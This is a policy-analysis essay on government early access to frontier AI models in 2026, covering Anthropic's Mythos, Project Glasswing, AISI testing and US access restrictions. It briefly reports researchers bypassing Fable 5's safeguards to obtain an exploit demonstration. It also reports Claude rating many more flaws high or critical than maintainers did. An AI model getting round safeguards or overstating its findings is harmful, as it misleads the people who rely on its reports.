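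Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's records nearly five months into the project for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but he could find only 202 in the detailed ledger behind it. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity's employer sells vulnerability data, so he isn't disinterested, but his figures come from Anthropic's own ledger. They are a good reason to treat the headline figure of 10,000 serious flaws as an upper estimate, particularly where nobody outside the partnership has checked the severity.

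Much of the benefit of early access also reaches people who never had it. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, whether or not their government belongs to the coalition. The benefit is exclusive to partners mainly in software that only they use, such as a bank's own payment system. Defensive access is therefore worth most to a state whose banks, hospitals and ministries run a lot of their own code. A state that mostly buys foreign software gets many of the repairs anyway, if it installs them.

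On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries, to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the new organisations included providers of power, water and healthcare, and that they had to meet security requirements before they got the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion brought the total to about 200 organisations, but Anthropic declined to name the new ones, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

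Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a partial list of the countries, which the Financial Times got from an unnamed source. The list includes India, New Zealand and Switzerland, which don't belong to the Network, and leaves out Britain, Kenya and Singapore, which do. Those members may be missing only because the list is partial, but the inclusion of three non-members suggests that Anthropic didn't require membership. A government that joined the Network hoping to get Mythos for its hospitals would have been seeking something that others got without joining.

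### Was Mythos really new?

Early access is worth less if other models can do the same job. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and criticises Anthropic for refusing to release the details behind its figures. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, other sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. Garrity cites Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real.

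AISI's test is the best reply to Schneier, because AISI doesn't depend on Anthropic's account of its own model. It ran several leading models on The Last Ones, and in April only Mythos finished. The newer version of Mythos that AISI tested in May also did better than GPT-5.5, according to Shah. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox. This is weaker evidence, because the two Firefox versions contained different code and Mozilla's staff may have searched harder the second time.

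Bailey told MPs that setting up an attack with Mythos still takes a lot of work, so the absence of a catastrophe proves little either way. Sceptics have a better case that Mythos was not unique. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reports that Australia's signals intelligence agency noted that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. However, finding a flaw is easier once someone else has shown where to look.

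On this evidence, Mythos was ahead of the models that AISI had compared it with in April, but probably not by enough to keep its users ahead for long. A short lead reduces the value of early access much more than the value of test results. If a rival model is about as good, a government that can't get Mythos can buy the rival. But the warning in AISI's report becomes more urgent, because more attackers will soon have a model that can do what Mythos did.

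### Can every member use what it receives?

A government also needs people and computers to make use of access. AISI's ten attempts at The Last Ones could have used up to a billion tokens for a single model. Its staff had designed the network for that test, and they later spent five months building another like it. An institute with a few testers could run the easier challenges but might have to rely on someone else for the harder ones, as Kenya did when Singapore ran its fraud tasks in the Network's third joint test.

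Even a perfect result is worth little to a state that can do little in response. Suppose preparing still costs 10 but, because the state has few security staff, cuts the harm only from 100 to 80. Without a test, the state does best not to prepare, at an average cost of 20. A perfect test lowers this to 18, so the result is worth 2 to this state and 8 to the better-equipped state. If a quarter of the value depends on acting before outsiders, the weaker state gains only 0.5 from membership.

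Defensive use has similar requirements. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* summarises official guidance that using AI to find flaws helps only organisations that can tell real flaws from false alarms and fix them. NCSC New Zealand tells network defenders in *Frontier AI* (2026) that sound security controls remain the best defence. A ministry that runs obsolete software might get a long list of flaws from Anthropic's Mythos and have no supplier to fix them. It would gain more from money for new systems, or from the help of a larger member's engineers, than from early access to the model.

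Adding users can also leave less access for the others, because each request to a model uses computer chips that could be serving someone else. White House officials reportedly worried in spring 2026 that admitting more users to Mythos would slow the government's own use of it. If they were right, access to a scarce model is much more like Buchanan's swimming pool than shared test results are, and the host state has a selfish reason to keep the club small.

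More chips would relieve that crowding, but they wouldn't add people to repair the flaws. Several maintainers of open-source software asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. If every new partner scans the same widely used programs, the same few maintainers must handle all the reports, and each partner may wait longer for the repairs it needs.

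## Who can withhold access, and how was that power used in 2026?

Three parties can keep a government from learning about an unreleased model. The developer can refuse to provide the model, the host state can stop the developer from providing it, and an institute that has already tested it can withhold the results. The host state has the most power, because it can order the developer not to share a model, and an institute can't report on a model it never received. In June 2026, the United States used export controls to cut off all foreigners from two models. In September, it reportedly asked two developers to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them.

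### What the developer and the institute control

AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company can leave, or stay and withhold a particular model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, as writing that an institute in this position "has no teeth".

Developers do get something in return for access. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June, AISI, the American government and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping it attack the model's safeguards. Anthropic later cited this work when it had to defend the model. But an American developer usually has more to gain from its own government, which is a large customer and can also restrict sales. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that giving the American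 government early access can help a company win contracts. When Washington and London want different things, the developer has good commercial reasons to side with Washington, even if no law requires it to.

An institute can withhold only what it has learned, but countries without access may badly want that knowledge. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star. AISI published its findings, but Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that later that month the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI's work. AISI could brief those countries privately or leave them with the published report.

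CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, points out that governments don't want to depend on AI developers' own claims or on classified American assessments. This makes an assessment from Britain's AISI more valuable to them. But AISI can't use that advantage freely if it wants developers to keep sending it models.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which offers the American government an exclusive look at powerful models before their release. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up the arrangement. It works as follows:

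1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
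4. The developer and the government work together to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an earlier version reportedly set the period at 90 days before lobbying shortened it.

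The order puts the American government ahead of all other partners, so an allied institute would have to wait. If a developer has a model ready 40 days before it goes on sale and American officials use all 30 of their days, the ally has ten days left for testing. If the model is ready only 30 days before the sale, the ally gets it on the same day as the public. The order doesn't forbid developers from sending a model to both governments at once, but a company that did so would be ignoring the sequence its own government asked for.

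An ally also can't check whether a model it hasn't received crossed the order's threshold or whether someone held it back for another reason. Latham & Watkins, an American law firm, notes that the order doesn't define "trusted partners" and that, because the tests are classified, even developers will need to ask the government whether the threshold applies to them. RUSI regards these secret criteria as the main difference between the order and other forms of government access.

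The order also doesn't provide for sharing the results with allied governments. It tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and it subjects the government's access to nondisclosure requirements. An American tester could therefore be unable to pass on a finding that an ally needs.

### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. A week later, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

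On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. According to the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic received the order by letter at 5:21 p.m., and it took effect immediately. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

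The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later learned that officials had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

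Anthropic thought this was far too little to justify recalling a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but through a transparent process set out in law.

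Most of the public technical detail comes from Anthropic, which was losing customers during the ban. Its argument is still fairly strong, because it named the models that could do the same work, and anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The government may also have been worried about more than this one report, since officials who had just learned of one way around the safeguards could reasonably wonder how many others there were.

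The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), all of them American, according to Chatham House. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would at first release its new GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

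Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the controls on both models had ended, but that the company was still coordinating with the government to give more domestic and international partners access to Mythos 5. Although no export order blocked access any longer, Anthropic wanted the government's agreement before it shared the model with foreigners. An ally would find this kind of control harder to contest than the June directive, because there is no order to object to.

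According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the directive ended the offer within days. The ban's terms also covered AISI's staff, because they were foreign nationals, but they had already tested the models and kept what they had learned.

The United States can withhold early access to a model for much longer than it can withhold a product on general sale. During the suspension, Anthropic had to take a widely sold model away from its American customers as well to keep it from foreigners, and neither the company nor the government could want that for long. A developer can keep an unreleased model from a foreign institute by leaving out that one tester, without its customers noticing.

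The American government gained better access from the dispute. On 30 June Anthropic promised "designated government partners" expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards. It also promised staff to work beside the government's testers, computing power for the testers' research, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and its threat intelligence reports before publication. Anthropic made these promises to the United States and made no matching offer to other governments in that announcement. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

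### Government approval of partner lists

In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government's explicit approval for which organisations could use their most capable hacking models. The requirement would cover Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The companies had previously chosen their own partners. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, one of the sources said the White House would make these decisions through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for information on software flaws.

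A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be accurate. An official with no legal power to approve a list can still tell a company which partners the government objects to, and a company that has just been unable to sell its best model for weeks is likely to listen. The June order had already provided for the government to help choose partners, and Lutnick's letter and OpenAI's announcement show that it did. It is much less certain that there is a standing requirement for the government to approve every partner, because that claim rests on two anonymous sources.

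If the CNBC report is right, the United States also controls defensive access. A British bank that wanted Mythos would need consent from both Anthropic and the US government, and AISI could not grant either. This power is limited because the United States doesn't control every supplier. On the day of the report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called this "concerning" and argued that a country that held back its own models would lose the race.

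### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the model was available to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the American government to admit others. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

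British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), people in Britain worried that only Washington would review frontier models in future. Anthropic doesn't seem to have turned against outside testing in general, since in the same week it promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the two companies treated AISI differently within days of each other.

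AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. Byrne had complained to him on 7 September that the committee had waited almost two months for AISI to confirm a meeting (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete said that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI was in daily conversation with companies, including Anthropic, and had tested Astra. Mint quotes him as saying that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

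This is a reasonable defence of AISI's usefulness. If several companies reach the same level of skill at about the same time, an institute that tests one of their models can warn its government about all of them. But it can't find the weaknesses in the safeguards of a model it hasn't seen. De Zoete's point about other countries shows that Anthropic hadn't singled Britain out, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping to gain access by joining the Network. Britain coordinated the Network, and Anthropic gave it no more access to Mythos 5.1 than it gave countries that had never joined.

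On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI each declined to comment to one of the two outlets.

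A senior American official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners. The official said the administration could ask this "because they're American companies" and that doing so had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The claim about past policy could be true even though AISI had tested several models before release, as long as American testers had seen them first. If so, the administration may have begun to insist on an existing policy.

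The American reasoning makes some sense for a model that can find flaws in widely used software. Each extra tester adds some risk until the flaws are fixed, and any government would want to protect its own networks first. But a delay also makes American users less safe if AISI would have found a hole in the model's safeguards. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Chatham House had argued in July that excluding foreign institutes does nothing to prepare the United States for a global crisis and weakens the evidence governments would need in one.

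Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, offered a more political explanation after the Mythos 5.1 decision. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. From that point of view, a British-led network of institutes that relies on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious". The officials quoted in the press did not give McBride's explanation, but if he is right, finishing the repairs to American systems would not be enough to restore Britain's access.

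The British government avoided criticising either the White House or the companies. A spokesperson said that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that Britain would continue to work with the United States on testing.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. The newspaper credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also credited a recent summit of ministers and technology executives with King Charles III.

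Narayan's statement is weaker evidence of restored access than the headlines suggested. The reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model he named was Google's. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the change, according to The Straits Times. British ministers had never publicly confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, as The Indian Express points out, so there was no official list of losses to check the recovery against. AISI's test of two OpenAI models without their usual safeguards, published on 1 December, is better evidence that OpenAI was cooperating, though it doesn't show when AISI received the models.

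| Model | When in 2026 | Did AISI have early access? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | April | Yes |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Yes, according to a British minister |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Yes |
| Anthropic's Opus 5.5; OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | October | AISI was testing it by 12 October |

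The only clear refusal of access was for Mythos 5.1. ITPro counted the September launches as a second refusal by Anthropic, but without confirmation from the company. Britain therefore lost less access than some coverage implied. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said he was very confident that AISI could test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

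### Would a legal right to test models help?

The EU has tried to make access less dependent on goodwill. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, its AI Office can demand information and documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, and under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself or through independent experts. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American order. A developer also can't end the AI Office's powers by leaving an agreement, as it could end AISI's access.

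The AI Office's powers probably don't cover the models that AISI nearly lost access to. The AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, but it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. On an ordinary reading, the AI Office can evaluate Fable 5 if Anthropic sells it in Europe, but it can't demand access to a model that Anthropic is still preparing. Its powers also wouldn't cover a model that only American organisations may use, as was the case with Mythos 5.1 in September.

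A restricted release that includes a few European organisations is harder to classify. Under the Act, supplying a model for free still counts as placing it on the market if the company does so in the course of a commercial activity. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a free trial for a handful of European banks meets that condition.

A developer can therefore avoid the AI Office by staying out of Europe. For a product on general sale, that would mean giving up a very large market, so the office has leverage. For a model with 200 approved users, leaving out the European ones costs the company little. If the host state forbade all foreign access, through a directive like the one in June, while the AI Office was demanding an evaluation, the company couldn't obey both. The office could punish it for refusing, but that would not give European testers the model.

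Europe's experience with Mythos doesn't suggest that legal power brings quick access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after negotiating for access for months, and it still did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give access to the AI Office, a separate EU body, because it is a regulator. A company that lets a regulator see a model early may help it build a case for a fine. AISI can't fine anyone, which may be one reason it saw Mythos 5 about three months before ENISA did. AISI also has more testers and has worked with the companies for longer, so its lack of legal power can't explain the whole gap.

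### What access is worth if the supplier can withdraw it

Early access meets the condition that a supplier can keep it from outsiders. But because the Network's members don't own the models, a developer or the American government can exclude them too. The Network had no way to prevent this in September, and Britain's own ministers negotiated with Washington to get access back. Britain received access as a favour from its suppliers and had no right to it as a member.

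A favour can still be valuable, but a state should allow for the chance of losing it. Suppose early access is worth 2 a year, and the state has to spend 4 at the start on testers and secure computers. Three years of certain access would be worth 6, which is more than the initial cost. But suppose there is an even chance at the end of each year that the supplier ends access for good. The state gets 2 in the first year, but on average it gets 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The total is then 3.5, which is less than the initial cost.

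Britain's actual risk may be lower than in this example, since the only confirmed loss was one model and the reported request lasted a few weeks at most after it became public. But its initial spending was large. The government has put £360 million into AISI, according to The Star, and much of what that money buys is less useful without new models to test. A smaller country with weaker ties to Washington would be more likely to lose access and less likely to regain it through negotiation.

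The threat of losing early access could in principle help hold a coalition together by giving members a reason to keep its rules. But in 2026, keeping its commitments to the Network didn't protect Britain, and nobody accused it of breaking any. The American official explained that the developers were American and that American systems came first. A government that wants early access would therefore gain more from good relations with the White House and the developers than from good standing in the Network.

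## Has gaining or losing access changed what governments do?

Access helps hold a coalition together only if it leads a state to join, stay or give something up when it otherwise would not have. A supplier can withhold early access from a government and still have no influence over its decisions. Nobody can observe what a government would have done with different access, so researchers have to look at the order of events, consider other possible explanations, and compare states that had different access.

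A government's action is weak evidence that access influenced it if the government would probably have done the same thing anyway. Suppose an ally had a 90% chance of signing an agreement if access didn't matter to it and a 95% chance if access did. An observer who was undecided before the ally signed should then be only about 51% confident that access mattered. An unexpected concession is much stronger evidence. Suppose the ally repealed a law it had defended for years, and the chance of that was 1% if access didn't matter and 20% if it did. The same observer should then be about 95% confident. No government is publicly known to have made a concession that surprising in 2026.

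### Why Europe joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative, launched in late 2025, to secure supplies of minerals, chips and data centres for AI. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined it on 23 June 2026, according to Stratfor's *EU, U.S., China* (2026). The American ban on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was still in force at the time, but the timing alone doesn't show that they joined to regain access.

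The order of events makes that unlikely. The member states' ambassadors approved EU participation on 3 June, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US 'Pax silica' initiative* (2026). That was nine days before the ban and came after months of internal deliberations, according to MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains* (2026). The EU already wanted access to Mythos that spring, so a general wish for good relations with Washington could still have played a part. But Anthropic had just offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which gave the EU less reason to make a concession to get it.

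The Europeans had other reasons to join. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission* reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted the US government to confirm that Europe could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. Several EU governments had also moved ahead on their own, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*, and Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted Europe to present a united front.

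The EU gave up little by signing. The declaration isn't legally binding, and the Commission told member states that the EU remained free to make its own regulations. France and others had asked for such assurances before they agreed.

Membership in Pax Silica didn't bring access to models either. Australia, Britain, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea all belonged before June, but the ban covered their citizens too. The EU signed in June but didn't get Mythos 5 until September.

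### Europe's second supplier

The EU negotiated separately for access to Mythos. After weeks without progress, Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to ask Anthropic for it, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Give EU's Cybersecurity Agency Access To Mythos*. When the ban interrupted the talks, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told leaders at the G7 summit that both sides had an interest in Europeans using the best models safely (Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*).

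She was asking for partnership, but her officials ruled out concessions on European law in return. On 1 July, the day after the ban ended, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU wanted to intensify its talks with Anthropic but that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that he also said that, in the meantime, the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model.

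The EU may have given Anthropic something in return for access to Mythos. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reported in June that the two sides still had to settle what access to EU systems the company would get. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of ENISA's access, but doesn't mention any such exchange. Any exchange would have been a commercial term agreed with a developer, so it wouldn't be evidence of loyalty to a coalition.

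OpenAI's model helps explain why the EU could be firm. A government that loses one model loses only what that model adds to the best one it still has. Suppose Mythos is worth 10 to the EU and GPT-5.5-Cyber is worth 8. Losing Mythos then leaves the EU worse off by 2. A concession with an even chance of restoring access is therefore worth 1, which might justify a friendly statement but hardly a change in the law. If the EU had lost both models and had no other, a concession with the same chance of restoring Mythos would be worth 5.

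By September ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Having access to both models protects the agency if one company refuses to cooperate, but it offers much less protection against the American government, because both companies are American. That month the White House asked both companies to hold models back from Britain's AISI.

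### Japan and the United Arab Emirates

Japan got access through its finance ministry. On 12 May, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent during his visit to Japan. The next day, *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, 2026) cited a person with direct knowledge who expected the country's three largest banks to get Mythos within about two weeks.

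Japan got access after three weeks. In *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (Financial Services Agency of Japan, 2026), the minister announced on 2 June that the Japanese government and some financial institutions now had access to Mythos Preview, and thanked the Americans for honouring their commitment. Asked about fees, she said the government had paid nothing and was not involved in the contracts between the companies.

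Katayama mentioned no policy concession, and the United States had its own reasons to help. She pointed to the large volume of instantaneous transactions between the two countries, which means a successful attack on a Japanese bank could quickly affect American ones. Anthropic may also simply have wanted to include Japan, among other countries, when it expanded Project Glasswing that same day.

Japan changed its domestic preparations by setting up a public-private working group on the risks Mythos posed to its financial system. It was also organising its own version of Glasswing with the suppliers that build its banks' software. The working group would have made sense even without access to Mythos, since criminals might eventually get a similar model anyway. Access gave the banks a more useful way to respond to that risk. Access didn't bring Japan into a coalition, because Japan already belonged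 to both Pax Silica and the Network.

The United Arab Emirates had asked for a say in the decisions as well as access. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that "trusted partners and strategic partners" should be included in the process, so that countries would apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them. He was offering some cooperation on controls in exchange for a say in them, which is the closest any of these cases comes to a bargain. But he made no specific commitment, and the Emirates had another reason to stay close to Washington. According to Chatham House, the country is one of the data centre sites in an international project run by OpenAI and the American government.

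### What Britain offered for restored access

Britain tried more visibly to regain access than Japan or the Emirates did. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said ministers had spent several weeks working with the American government and the developers, including at the United Nations in New York (ANI's *Build machines that serve us*). The threat to AISI's access changed how British ministers spent their time.

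Losing and regaining access didn't change Britain's position on global AI rules, its main disagreement with the US. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Britain had its access back by mid-October. On 30 November Burnham was still arguing for global rules. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda during Britain's G20 presidency and said he hoped for a global agreement (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)).

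NDTV Profit reports that some politicians were pressing Burnham to regulate American developers more strictly. If he held back to protect AISI's access, Britain made a concession without announcing it. But inaction alone would be weak evidence of this, because a government that wants American investment has other reasons to regulate American companies lightly.

There is better evidence that test results affect what Britain does at home. AISI gave Burnham the results of its hardest cyberattack test before he spoke on 30 November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The National Cyber Security Centre then warned organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date and urged them to disconnect any system that didn't need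 to be online. One of its officials said that only the urgency of this advice was new.

The results may also have made Burnham's speech more forceful, but he had proposed global standards two months earlier. If the results did influence him, they strengthened his case for a policy that the host state opposed. The United States gains leverage from supplying information only if the recipient would give something up to keep receiving it.

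### New Zealand's nuclear ban

The United States has cut an ally's access to information before. In February 1985, David Lange's Labour government in New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons. The United States cancelled joint exercises and stopped providing much of the military intelligence it had shared with New Zealand. In August 1986 it also suspended its security guarantee to New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 defence treaty between the two countries and Australia.

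Some intelligence sharing continued. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency stayed in the arrangement with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia now called the Five Eyes. In *Secret Power* (1996), the New Zealand journalist Nicky Hager drew on interviews with intelligence staff to argue that the partners kept exchanging intercepted communications through the dispute. New Zealand even opened a new interception station at Waihopai in 1989. Australia also kept its own defence and intelligence ties with New Zealand, although it couldn't freely pass on American material.

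New Zealand kept its ban and made it law in June 1987, in the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act. The opposition National Party accepted the ban in 1990, shortly before it won power, and left the law in place. American cooperation gradually returned anyway, and the law was still in force when an American destroyer visited in 2016.

The New Zealand case is evidence against the idea that losing information makes allies comply, but the loss was only partial. Lange's government kept its signals intelligence and had Australia as a second supplier, much as the EU had OpenAI. The nuclear ban was also popular, so the government would have lost votes by reversing it.

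The same government did give way to pressure on trade. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour. New Zealand imprisoned two of them, and France obstructed some of New Zealand's exports. In 1986, under a ruling by the United Nations secretary-general, New Zealand transferred the agents to a French military base in the Pacific. France apologised, paid 7 million dollars and agreed not to oppose imports of New Zealand butter into Britain. Both sides gained from the settlement, but it suggests that a threat to farmers' incomes mattered more than losing intelligence reports, which few voters ever saw.

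### Monitoring data and the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 can be used to test the opposite case, in which a state gains information by joining. Its Vienna-based organisation runs a worldwide network of instruments that detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles from nuclear explosions. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, but any state that signs can already receive the network's data and analysis.

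More than 180 states have signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but that is weak evidence that access to shared data persuades governments to join. Most of them signed in the 1990s, before most of the treaty's monitoring network was running. Some may have signed because they expected to receive data later, but a wish to end nuclear testing and pressure from other governments explain the signatures at least as well.

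The data has also not changed the positions of the states whose agreement matters most. India, Pakistan and North Korea are among the 44 and have never signed. The United States and China signed in 1996 but haven't ratified. They already get the data as signatories, so it gives them no reason to ratify. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but remained a signatory and so kept its access. That is consistent with Russia valuing the data enough to accept the small burden of staying a signatory, although it also had diplomatic reasons not to leave altogether.

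Outsiders don't miss much, either. Public earthquake monitors detected North Korea's tests, and governments could read about them within hours. In the terms used for the Network, the members' advantage is small, while a state that wants to keep the option of testing nuclear weapons would give up a great deal by joining, so better data would hardly change its decision.

### Do restrictions make allies comply or build alternatives?

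The events of 2026 could mean that losing access makes allies more careful to stay on good terms with Washington, or that it drives them to build their own models or use ones that nobody can withdraw. RUSI warned that the June ban would push governments towards "AI sovereignty" and open-weight models. A. J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were concluding they would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't".

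There are more plans for alternatives than public concessions. In June a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said they would design what they called Britain's first fully sovereign frontier model. In November the German government presented a plan to help create at least three European frontier laboratories by 2030, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *Directorul general Mistral*. In December the leaders of six European countries and eight large companies pledged to put Europe back in the AI race. At the same event, von der Leyen said that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year (cursdeguvernare.ro's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*).

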